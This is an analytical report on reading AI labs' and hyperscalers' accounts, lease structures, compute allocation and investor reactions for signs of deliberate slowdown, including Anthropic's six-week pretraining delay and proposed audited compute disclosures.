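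| Chip spending in 2027 | Units added | Fleet at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Up 84%, as in the recent trend | 150 | 250 |
| Unchanged | 82 | 182 |
| Down 20% | 65 | 165 |
| Down 50% | 41 | 141 |
| None | 0 | 100 |

After a 20% cut, the company would still have 65% more computing power than a year earlier. Its fleet would shrink only if it retired old chips faster than it bought new ones. But a competitor that stayed on the trend would have 250 units, leaving the company with a third less. The cut would be a sacrifice in a race, but it would not stop the company from training larger models than before.

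The share of a company's computing fleet that goes to R&D can matter more than its chip spending. Suppose two companies each start with 100 units of compute and use half for R&D. Company A cuts chip spending by 20%, which still adds to its fleet, and keeps the R&D share at half, so its R&D compute rises from 50 units to about 83. Company B raises spending by 84% but lowers the R&D share to a fifth, so its R&D compute stays at 50. A rival that looked only at spending would conclude that A was holding back and B was racing.

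How much faster does A's research go? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress, meaning better algorithms and training methods, is proportional to:

(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In this model, software progress requires both researchers to come up with ideas and chips to test them. With the same research labor, A's 65% increase in R&D compute speeds up its software progress by about 25%. If A had stayed on the spending trend and kept half its fleet for R&D, its software progress would have sped up by about 51%. The exponents are one modeler's choice, but any similar formula implies that when R&D compute falls, progress falls by a smaller percentage.

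AI systems also do some of the research. Tadepalli cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI accounts for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's R&D, but argues that the share is below 50% after allowing for growth in R&D compute. The more AI contributes, the less a rival can infer about research speed from the number of chips or staff.

### How long each step takes

A decision to slow down can take anywhere from a few days to several years to affect R&D compute.

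| Decision | Time before R&D compute changes |
|---|---|
| Move chips from research to customers | Days |
| Leave a short-term rental, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX | 90 days from the earliest notice date |
| Order fewer chips | Several months to more than a year |
| Build fewer data centers | One to four years, or longer if the site needs a new grid connection |

Nvidia has warned in its annual reports that manufacturing its products can take more than 12 months. The time needed to get a building ready varies more. In 2024, xAI got its first large cluster in Memphis running in 122 days because it used an existing factory, whereas a large campus on empty land usually takes years to build.

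These delays are a problem for a rival that relies on financial disclosures. If a company cancels a campus due to open in 2029, it may write off the land within months, but its training runs in 2027 and 2028 can go ahead as planned. Moving chips from research to customer work slows research immediately but leaves spending unchanged. Capital spending is therefore better evidence of how much a company could train in a few years than of how much it is training now.

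### What the accounts show about research and inference

Companies traditionally sort costs by purpose. Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver the products it sells, and for an AI lab that includes much of its inference. R&D expense includes researchers' pay, experiments and training runs. A rival with both figures could roughly guess how a lab divides its computing power.

Anthropic's accounts apparently disclose less than this. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and total operating expenses of $17.5 billion. The difference is close to the reported operating loss of $567 million, so the expenses seem to include the cost of serving customers, which many companies deduct separately. The headline figures also combine compute and infrastructure into one sum, although Anthropic needs computing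 power to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" its models, according to the prospectus.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Nearly $10 billion | About $1.70 |

The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The third-quarter computing cost comes from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You, who puts OpenAI's equivalent growth rate at 3x per year.

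Anthropic calls the ratio in the last column compute efficiency and presents it to investors as a measure of business performance. It could also be a crude test of restraint. If Anthropic moved chips from research to paying customers, revenue would rise while the computing bill stayed the same, so the ratio would go up.

But the ratio also rises when business is good. It was about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 and tripled in six months as sales grew rapidly. It fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought more short-term capacity, which is expensive. Prices also affect the ratio. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A rival that read a high ratio as a sign of restraint would have been most reassured in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 144%.

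A rival also cannot assume that more revenue means more chips serving customers. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the raw computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6 times. If one lab's fleet had improved at those rates, it could have served the same customers with about 43% less raw computing power and used the rest for research.

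An outsider can't tell how much Anthropic spends on frontier training by matching its bills to its suppliers. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to distribute its work among several types of chip and several clouds. Unless a contract reserves certain chips for training, Anthropic might be paying Google or Amazon more because it is doing more research, serving more customers or getting a better price from that supplier.

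OpenAI's accounts for 2025 list cost of revenue separately. The journalist Ed Zitron made them public and the Financial Times verified them, but OpenAI has not filed them with the SEC. According to a summary by Cape Fear Advisors, revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion. Microsoft received about 81% of the cost of revenue and close to half of all costs.

These percentages give a rough idea of OpenAI's spending on research. Half of all costs would be $17 billion. If cost of revenue had been $10 billion, Microsoft would have received $8.1 billion of it, leaving up to $8.9 billion of the $17 billion under other headings, probably mostly R&D. If cost of revenue had been $14 billion, the remainder would have been at most $5.7 billion. Even that would overstate research spending if some of the money was not for computing, since Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue.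 A lab could also count the cost of serving free users as marketing, which would make the remainder even harder to interpret.

Epoch AI has estimated that most of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024 went to R&D. Only a minority of that R&D spending paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, unreleased models and other research. A lab can therefore postpone a large training run and still have plenty of use for its research chips.

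### What a new accounting rule will add

From 2027, listed US companies will have to break down their expenses in more detail. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, issued the requirement in November 2024 as Accounting Standards Update 2024-03. For each main expense line in the income statement, a company will have to disclose in a note how much is inventory purchases, employee pay, depreciation (the part of an asset's cost charged to a given year) and amortization of intangible assets. It can describe the rest in words.

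The rule could be quite informative about a hyperscaler that owns its chips. Suppose its R&D expense is $60 billion, made up of $30 billion in pay, $20 billion in depreciation and $10 billion in other costs. At present, a rival may see only the $60 billion. Under the new rule, it would also see the $20 billion, much of which might be for research chips. If that figure fell to $10 billion the next year while depreciation in cost of revenue rose by $10 billion, the company would probably have moved equipment from research to serving customers. The company could still hide the change by altering how it allocates shared equipment between R&D and cost of revenue.

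The rule will add less information about a lab that rents its chips, because cloud bills are not a required category and will usually fall into the remainder. The rule also requires a company to break down its existing expense lines but not to create new ones. So if Anthropic keeps reporting compute as a single line, the note could show how much of it is depreciation, but not how much is research. Depreciation should matter more at Anthropic as it starts to equip its own dedicated data centers.

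Companies that use the calendar year must apply the rule to their annual accounts for 2027, published in early 2028, and to their interim accounts from the first quarter of 2028. Microsoft has a different fiscal year, so its first annual report under the rule will come out in the summer of 2028. Companies may adopt the rule early. They don't have to restate earlier years, so a rival may have to wait until early 2029 to compare one full year with the next.

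### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

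Other research and development continued, and Anthropic still had customers to serve. Its computing bills also continued. An average six weeks of the $70.7 billion that it owes for the 12 months after September 30 comes to:

$70.7 billion × 6/52 ≈ $8.2 billion

The bill for these six weeks was probably lower, because Anthropic's costs are rising through the year. At the third quarter's rate, six weeks of computing would cost about $4.6 billion. Either way, postponing the run did not release Anthropic from its contracts.

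Amodei announced the delay in an essay on his website. Anthropic had by then published its prospectus and the amendments of November 2 and 10, so a rival could not have learned of the announcement from those filings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and saw most forms of pacing as a job for the whole industry. He also described the company's core business plan as using AI to improve its own successors. Someone who relied on the prospectus might have been surprised by a delay only a month later.

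Anthropic's next required report is probably its annual report for 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) classifies the company as a non-accelerated filer, a category that has 90 days after the end of the year to file. That would make the report due on March 31, 2027, more than two months after pretraining is supposed to begin. Even then, Anthropic might not have to mention the delay. A six-week delay that doesn't change sales or contracts may not matter much to investors, and a delayed training run is not one of the events that require a Form 8-K.

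An earlier pause shows how such a delay can go unnoticed in a company's accounts. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic's pause fell in the third quarter, when its computing costs rose from $5.6 billion to nearly $10 billion, so a rival with only the accounts would have thought the company was speeding up.

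### Why six weeks may mean only a few days

Amodei called the November delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, has a model that predicts the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the actual postponement will be slightly longer.

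The estimate is so low because Anthropic did not stop the rest of its research. While the run is delayed, researchers can keep improving the algorithms and data it will use. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the resulting stock of unused improvements a software overhang. When the run starts, it can produce a better model than it would have in November, which makes up for much of the lost time.

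Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. If it kept doing this while AI took over AI research, Lifland expects the wait would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that how a lab uses its models can matter more than when it starts a training run. The wait would not obviously change the lab's accounts either.

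If the two-to-three-day estimate is right, the November delay is a weak signal of restraint, because a lab that was still racing could have imitated it without falling far behind. Such a lab might lose some sales by releasing its next model later, but it could use the chips for other work in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Neither could settle the question from Anthropic's accounts.

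### The figure that financial statements lack

A rival needs to know what share of a lab's computing power goes into making models more capable. The AI Futures Project wants labs to report this share regularly and outside auditors to check it. The project calls these reports "verified compute allocation disclosures."

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a lab could report what it uses its compute for. The lab would log each job with the chips it used, the time it took and the person or account responsible. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. Every two weeks, for example, it might publish the totals, its estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the report.

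The table applies the percentages in their invented example to a quarterly computing bill of $10 billion, close to Anthropic's in the third quarter. Capabilities R&D in the left-hand column includes a small amount of customer traffic that the lab later uses for training.

| Use of computing power | Normal development | Deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 66%, or $6.6 billion | 20%, or $2.0 billion |
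| Serving customers | 19%, or $1.9 billion | 51%, or $5.1 billion |
| Everything else, including safety research and idle chips | 15%, or $1.5 billion | 29%, or $2.9 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The lab has cut capabilities R&D by 70%, but its total computing bill has not changed. Tadepalli's formula implies that software progress would slow by about 42% if research labor stayed the same. If customers wanted the extra capacity, revenue would rise, and investors might think the lab was simply doing well.

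Labs have begun to publish a little of this information. In September, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute between July 13 and 20 and that R&D done by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both are shares of R&D compute, not of all computing power, and the first would still be 6% if Anthropic halved its R&D compute and cut safety work in proportion. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says that it expects its numbers to shift if labs coordinate on a slower pace, and that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

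An auditor would have to establish that the lab had described its known chips correctly and that it had no others. Financial statements could help with the second task. If an hour on a standard chip cost $2, a $10 billion quarterly bill would pay for 5 billion chip-hours. If the lab's log contained only 4 billion, the auditor should ask what happened to the rest. Prices differ between contracts, so the check would catch a large gap more reliably than a small one.

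Misclassified work would be harder to catch. A lab could label capabilities research as safety research, or do some of its capabilities research with another company's models. Dean and Larsen concede that a lab determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a reported 20% could really be 26%, which is still far below 66%. A false label in a voluntary report might carry little penalty. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires from large developers, then moving the reports into financial disclosures or another channel with real legal liability.

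Even audited reports of this kind might not have revealed Anthropic's November delay. The proposal counts experiments and training runs together as capabilities R&D, so that category's share would have stayed the same if Anthropic had used the chips freed by the delay for experiments. The auditor would have had to check individual jobs in the log to confirm the delay.

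## Accounting choices that change the reported figures

Any estimate of research computing based on capex depends on what the company counts as capex. Under US accounting rules, four hyperscalers could acquire identical data centers on the same day and correctly report very different amounts.

### What each company counts

Leases cause much of the difference between companies' reported capital spending. Under a finance lease, the tenant repays principal with interest, as if it had bought the asset on credit. An operating lease works like ordinary rent. Companies also differ over whether they count equipment as capital spending when it arrives or when they pay for it.

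| Company | Headline capex | When a finance lease enters the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cash paid for property and equipment, minus sale proceeds and incentives | Never |
| Alphabet | Cash paid for property and equipment | Never |
| Meta | Cash paid for property and equipment, plus principal payments on finance leases | Gradually, as Meta pays off the principal |
| Microsoft | Property and equipment received, including assets on finance leases | In full, on the day the lease begins |

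Outsiders often adjust these figures. Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion figure for Amazon's third-quarter spending includes finance leases, but Amazon's $220 billion forecast covers only cash. Comparing the two directly would overstate how much of the year's budget Amazon had used.

The definition of capex also affects free cash flow. In the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft had operating cash flow of $35.8 billion and capex of $37.5 billion including finance leases, according to CTech. It reported free cash flow of $5.9 billion because it subtracted only the $29.9 billion it had paid in cash for property and equipment. Subtracting the full capex figure would give a shortfall of $1.7 billion. Evalueserve's *Hyperscalers Capex Vs Returns* (2026) asks whether companies use finance leases to make their free cash flow look better than it is.

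Industry totals also depend on what is counted as capital spending. In July, FactSet (2026) expected the cash capex of five hyperscalers to exceed $690 billion in their 2026 fiscal years, but put their guidance for calendar 2026 at close to $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments. Some of the gap comes from comparing fiscal years with the calendar year.

Payment dates can also affect the reported figures. If $10 billion of servers arrive in December and the buyer pays in January, Microsoft would count them in the year they arrived, and the other three companies would count them in the year they paid. At the end of March 2026, Alphabet owed $24.1 billion for capex it had already incurred, twice as much as a year earlier, according to om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026). Meta had $16.0 billion of unpaid property and equipment, up from $9.3 billion.

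### Four ways to acquire the same data centers

Suppose a company wants data centers that cost $41 billion to build. It could buy them outright, take a 20-year finance lease whose payments are worth $41 billion today, or take an operating lease. It could also form a joint venture with an investor, put up 20% of the cost ($8.2 billion) while the investor funds the rest, and rent the data centers from the venture on an operating lease. The table shows first-year capex under each company's definition, assuming 5% interest on the finance lease.

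| Arrangement | Amazon or Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy outright | $41 billion | $41 billion | $41 billion |
| Finance lease | None | About $1.2 billion | $41 billion |
| Operating lease | None | None | None |
| 20% stake and operating lease | None | None | None |

The company gets the same buildings in every case. With the joint venture, the $8.2 billion appears in the cash-flow statement as an investment, not as a purchase of property. The rent on an operating lease reduces profit and operating cash flow, but the reduction is spread over many years.

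US accounting rules set several tests for classifying a lease, so a company can't just choose the label it prefers. Under one test, a lease that covers most of a building's remaining life is a finance lease, and companies commonly take "most" to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease meets this test if the building is expected to last another 20 years, but not if it is expected to last another 30. When Microsoft assumed longer building lives, fewer of its leases met the test, which lowered its forecast in July.

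If the company bought the chips itself, they would still appear in its reported figures under any of these arrangements. The $41 billion pays for buildings, power, cooling and connectivity. If those make up a third of the total cost, as Van Nieuwerburgh assumes, the company needs another $82 billion of servers and other equipment to fill the buildings.

### Meta's ventures in Louisiana and Texas

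Meta has used the joint-venture arrangement for its campuses in Louisiana and Texas. The Louisiana venture, with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, will cost $27 billion (Meta, 2025). The Texas venture, with the asset manager BlackRock, is for a $14 billion campus in El Paso (Meta, 2026). Meta owns 20% of each venture, and the investors' funds own the rest.

The Texas deal shows how spending can leave Meta's capex. Meta had already started construction, and agreed to put land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion into the venture. It would take out about $1 billion in cash, leaving $1.3 billion invested alongside BlackRock's $4.9 billion, roughly the agreed fifth of the total. The campus would still need about $11.7 billion of work, which would have counted as Meta's capex if Meta had kept the site. Instead, the venture spends that money, while Meta manages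 construction and is the only tenant at first.

The investors borrow much of their share. Beignet Investor, the company that holds Blue Owl's stake in the Louisiana project, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to Villpress' *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. Meta's long-term debt was $58.7 billion in March 2026, and would have been almost half as large again if Meta had issued the bonds itself. The Texas project involves another $12.5 billion of debt. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* that this arrangement keeps most of the cost off Meta's balance sheet.

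Meta's leases run for four years at first, though it can extend them to 20. Lenders need protection in case Meta leaves early, so it has guaranteed part of the buildings' value. For example, if Meta left a campus when the guaranteed value was $25 billion and the market value was $20 billion, it could owe the venture $5 billion. The guarantees start at about $28 billion in Louisiana and $13 billion in Texas, and decline over time.

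These guarantees would cost Meta little if it slowed down alone, because its rivals would still want the buildings, which would keep their value. If the whole industry slowed, the buildings would probably be worth less and Meta could owe billions.

Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for January to March describes the Louisiana venture in a note on investments. The note gives Meta's stake as $2.37 billion, the rent for the first four years as $12.31 billion, and Meta's maximum possible loss as $45.99 billion. The last figure exceeds the cost of the campus because it adds together the stake, the rent, the full guarantee and the money Meta still has to contribute. A reader can work out the contribution by subtraction:

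$45.99 billion − $2.37 billion − $12.31 billion − $28 billion ≈ $3.3 billion

Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it doesn't consider a payment probable. The note also doesn't mention Beignet's bonds.

Fitzgerald did not know whether Meta's 20% share would appear in its capex. The 10-Q suggests that it won't. The recorded value of the stake rose by $540 million during the quarter, close to the $544 million Meta spent on investments of this general type, which it reports separately from purchases of property.

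### Who controls the venture

Meta can leave the venture out of its accounts only if it is not the venture's "primary beneficiary". The primary beneficiary is the party that has power over the activities that most affect the venture's finances and has a potentially significant share of its losses or gains. Meta argues that the most important decisions are about finding new tenants or selling the buildings, and that it doesn't control those decisions. If Meta had to include the venture, its reported capex would include the venture's construction spending, even though nothing had changed at the site.

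deepquarry and McKenna, in *Beyond the hype*, describe the dispute over this judgment. Jonathan Weil, a Wall Street Journal columnist, found it implausible that buildings designed for Meta's AI work were general-purpose property that other tenants could readily use. He thought the accounting played down how much capital Meta's AI plans required. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for material questions that demand especially difficult judgment from the auditor.

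Weil called this a red flag. deepquarry and McKenna disagree, because auditors use the label for hard questions whether or not the company's answer is aggressive. Neither takes a position on whether Meta is right. For a competitor, the label is mainly useful for finding a footnote worth reading. SEC staff have also drawn attention to such judgments, so the treatment of future ventures could change.

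### Chips and buildings that suppliers help finance

An AI lab can also lease chips instead of buying them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that finances equipment and buildings for Anthropic. Investors have committed $34.5 billion of it for more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who have a claim on the racks if Anthropic stops paying.

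Anthropic has a short financial history, so lenders would normally charge it a high rate. Broadcom, which benefits when more TPUs go into use, has agreed to cover some of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. Of that, $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government bonds and $24 billion pays 5.75%. The other $4.5 billion has no support and is repaid last, so it pays 8.5%. At that rate, interest on the $24 billion would be $660 million a year higher. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that saving, since the $24 billion is also repaid before the $4.5 billion.

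Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle owed $25 billion of supported debt and $4 billion of unsupported debt, and the racks then sold for $15 billion. The supported lenders would receive the $15 billion, and Broadcom would pay them the other $10 billion. The unsupported lenders would get nothing from the sale. Broadcom could instead take over the lease, which would keep the chips in use.

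The buildings have similar backing. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents the space and supplies it to Anthropic, and Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can pay the missed rent and assume the lease, or pay to end it. Google also received rights to acquire shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf.

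Little of this borrowing would show up in the capex of the companies readers would think to check. Anthropic has lease obligations, while Google and Broadcom have given guarantees that cost them no cash unless someone defaults. The racks and buildings belong to companies set up for each deal. Some of the developers behind them, including TeraWulf, are publicly listed, so outsiders can follow part of the construction through their accounts.

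Broadcom's guarantee could also provide evidence about deliveries. Lenders release their money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, with around $24 billion due to be released by summer 2027. Broadcom's exposure grows with each delivery and shrinks as Anthropic pays. If Broadcom published its current exposure and the figure stopped growing in early 2027, deliveries would probably have stopped too, though the cause could be either a factory problem or a decision by Anthropic.

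Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. If so, a competitor has less reason to blame a spending cut on a shortage of money. But the analysis dates from August, before the sell-off in AI shares that led some of OpenAI's investors to reduce their commitments.

### How long a server lasts

The useful life of a server is the number of years over which a company spreads the server's cost. Depreciation on $60 billion of servers is $10 billion a year over six years and $15 billion a year over four. The machines in operation and the $60 billion of capex are the same in both cases.

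Changing the estimate partway through has a larger effect. After two years on the six-year schedule, $40 billion of the cost remains. If the company then shortens the servers' estimated total life to four years, it has to charge $20 billion in each of the next two years.

For several years, the hyperscalers mostly lengthened their estimates of how long servers last. Microsoft raised its estimate from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years in January 2025 and expected the change to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. At the same time, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers to five years, from the six it had adopted in 2024, citing the faster pace of AI development. Alphabet still uses six years for most servers and networking equipment.

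Critics think these estimates are too long for AI chips. Evalueserve suggests a life of three to five years and asks how much companies will have to spend each year just to replace old hardware. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because the chips stay in service that long, and that chips it released in 2020 were still heavily used. Hood's remark that many of Microsoft's chips were already under contract for most of their useful life supports the companies' side.

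Both sides could be partly right, because a chip can be too slow for frontier training and still earn money by answering customers' questions. A six-year useful life doesn't mean the chip will be used for frontier research for all six years. The useful life also depends on how fast the technology improves. If developers slowed down together, old chips would stay competitive for longer, and a company could justifiably extend their useful lives. But an extension also raises reported profit, so it is poor evidence that a company expects a slowdown.

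Outsiders can roughly check the useful life a company assumes for its equipment. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta recorded $4.38 billion of depreciation on servers and network equipment that had cost about $102 billion (the average over the quarter). At that rate, Meta would write off the cost in 5.8 years, close to its stated policy. A four-year life would have added about $2 billion of depreciation in the quarter, equal to 9% of operating profit.

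### Choices that could fake restraint and choices that could hide it

A company could fake restraint by lowering its reported capex while acquiring the same computing power. Suppose it plans to spend $100 billion, including $20 billion on buildings. If it moves the buildings into a venture like Meta's, its capex falls to $80 billion and it can announce a 20% cut, even though its chips still arrive on schedule. Leasing the chips from a company like AI XPV Platform could lower the figure much further.

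Paying suppliers late lowers reported capex only temporarily. Delaying payment of $5 billion in bills from December to January lowers one year's capex and raises the next year's by the same amount. To keep appearing to have cut spending, a company would have to delay a larger amount each year.

A company could also make choices that hide a real slowdown, perhaps because it fears that customers or investors would mistake caution for weakness. It could buy a data center it already rents, which would increase capex without adding any chips. Microsoft could replace operating leases with finance leases on the same buildings and report higher capex as soon as the new leases began.

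A slowdown can also be hidden unintentionally. If Alphabet had stopped ordering equipment at the end of March, it would still have had $24.1 billion in bills to pay, equal to about two-thirds of its capex for that quarter. Similarly, Meta would still report principal payments on leases it had taken years earlier.

Once the new FASB rule makes companies disclose the depreciation within their R&D expense, changes to the estimated useful life of equipment can make that figure misleading in either direction. Extending the life of research servers from four years to six could cut their depreciation by a third, which would look as if the company had moved equipment out of research. Shortening the life could make depreciation rise even while the company was buying less equipment.

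Nothing suggests that these companies chose their accounting to mislead competitors. They have ordinary reasons to want less debt on their balance sheets and more flexible leases, and companies that are still racing have those reasons too.

### What a careful reader can reconstruct

Most of these choices are visible in the filings. Epoch AI compares companies by adding the cash each paid for property and equipment to the value of the assets each obtained under new finance leases. This largely removes the difference between Microsoft's definition and the others. Meta's headline figure includes principal payments on finance leases, so anyone starting from it has to subtract those payments first to avoid counting the same leased asset twice.

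The balance sheet can reveal equipment that a company has received but not yet paid for. Property loses recorded value through depreciation, and it leaves the total when a company prepares to sell it. Adding both back to the change in the total gives a rough figure for what the company acquired. For Meta in the first quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars:

194.78 − 176.40 + 5.68 + 1.48 = 25.54

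Meta's headline capex for the quarter was $19.8 billion, which understated its expansion by more than a fifth. Unpaid bills and new finance leases probably explain most of the difference.

The $1.48 billion in that sum was mostly land and unfinished data centers that Meta planned to contribute to a third party for joint development, so it also gave investors early notice of such a deal. The 10-Q didn't name the site, but Meta announced the El Paso venture about three months later. During the quarter, Meta also spent $118 million on assets it was preparing to dispose of, which it reported on a separate line and left out of its capex figure.

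Another useful figure is construction in progress, the cost of buildings and equipment not yet in service. Meta's rose from $50.5 billion to $61.0 billion during the quarter, reaching almost 25% of the total cost of its owned and finance-leased property. If a company stopped starting new projects, this figure should fall as existing sites opened, even if old bills kept capex high. Late deliveries could keep the figure up by delaying those openings.

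Some footnotes disclose an amount but not its purpose. Alphabet disclosed $40.7 billion of future funding commitments to entities it did not necessarily control, including a $30 billion equity derivative. According to om.co, this looks like funding for an AI infrastructure vehicle, but a commitment to invest in another AI company could look much the same.

Meta's note on Louisiana supports a rough estimate of the pace of construction. Meta's stake grew by $540 million in the quarter, and Meta pays a fifth of the cost. If its partner contributed in proportion and the venture spent the money as it came in, the venture spent about $2.7 billion on the campus in three months. If Meta's contributions stopped before the venture had spent the $27 billion, a competitor would have reason to look at satellite images of the site.

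## How investors reward and punish spending cuts

Shareholders closely watch reported capex, which a company can lower by moving data centers into joint ventures. When a company changes its spending plans, its share price often moves within minutes, which affects the value of employees' stock and how cheaply the company can raise money. Investors can push a company to cut spending or to keep spending, so a rival that sees a cut needs to know whether investors were pushing for it or against it.

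### Share prices after spending announcements

The table shows how far shares moved by the close on the first trading day after seven announcements. Each company also published its quarterly results.

| Trading day | Company | Share price | Spending news | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 31, 2025 | Meta | Up 11% | Bottom of 2025 range raised by $2 billion | Revenue up 22% |
| October 30, 2025 | Meta | Down 11% | A notably larger increase to come in 2026 | Tax charge of about $16 billion |
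| October 30, 2025 | Alphabet | Up 2.5% | Higher forecast for 2025 | First quarter with revenue above $100 billion |
| October 30, 2025 | Microsoft | Down 3% | Faster growth than analysts expected | Azure revenue up 40% |
| January 29, 2026 | Meta | Up 10% | $115–135 billion for 2026, after $72 billion in 2025 | Strong revenue forecast |
| January 29, 2026 | Microsoft | Down 10% | Record $37.5 billion in one quarter | Azure growth slightly slower; 45% of backlog from OpenAI |
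| February 6, 2026 | Amazon | Down 6% | $200 billion for 2026 | Weak profit forecast |

All seven announcements pointed to heavy or rising spending, but the shares moved in both directions. January 29 offers the cleanest comparison, because Meta and Microsoft had both reported the evening before. Meta planned to raise its capex by at least 59%, and its shares rose. Microsoft's shares fell by about as much as Meta's rose.

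Kahn (2025), in *AI bubble talk grips the market. The C-suite?*, attributed investors' reactions in October 2025 to how soon the spending would bring in revenue. Alphabet's search and cloud businesses were already growing, while Meta was spending on "super-intelligence" that would earn little in the near term. This explanation also fits January, when Meta forecast strong revenue.

Investors were more demanding by the summer of 2026. Short (2026) observed in *AI Capex Hits a Tipping Point as Investors Demand More Corporate Discipline* that Alphabet's shares fell after solid results and that investors were punishing companies for spending more than expected. Apple, which had largely stayed out of the spending race, had just become the world's most valuable company again. According to Axios' *AI's bottomless pit problem*, SpaceX shares hit a new low in August, the day after the company beat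 revenue forecasts, because Musk's investment plans worried investors. Meanwhile, strong cloud results and large backlogs had helped Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Fast growth did not always satisfy investors. In October, Amazon said its cloud division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, but Fitzgerald notes that Wall Street was disappointed with the company's results.

### Separating spending from the other news

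None of these price moves measures the effect of capex alone. Economists try to isolate such effects with event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return they would have expected from the wider market:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

This removes the effect of a good or bad day for all shares, but not the effect of a tax charge announced in the same release. It works best for announcements that are mainly about spending.

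McConnell and Muscarella (1985) found in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* that shares in industrial companies rose when the companies announced plans to increase capital spending and fell when they announced plans to cut it. Shares in public utilities showed no significant reaction. However, shares fell when companies announced plans to spend more on oil exploration. The economist Michael Jensen took this as evidence that managers with plenty of spare cash were wasting it.

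The study is four decades old and doesn't cover anything like an AI data center. But it suggests that investors normally treat a cut as bad news, perhaps because they assume managers have run out of profitable projects. So a fall in share price after a cut may reflect fears of weak demand rather than the cost of restraint. But if investors think AI companies resemble the oil companies of that period, they will welcome a cut.

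### The pressure from free cash flow

Free cash flow pays for dividends, share buybacks and debt repayments. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion in the previous 12 months. It was still $150.6 billion in the 12 months to June. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, with Alphabet's at −$9.1 billion.

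A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell new shares. Short counted more than 100 announcements of new share sales by listed companies worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, the most in five years, and linked the surge to AI spending. An analyst at S&P Global told Axios that investors "are not rewarding negative free cash flow." Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, answered such worries in October by saying the company could fund its plan.

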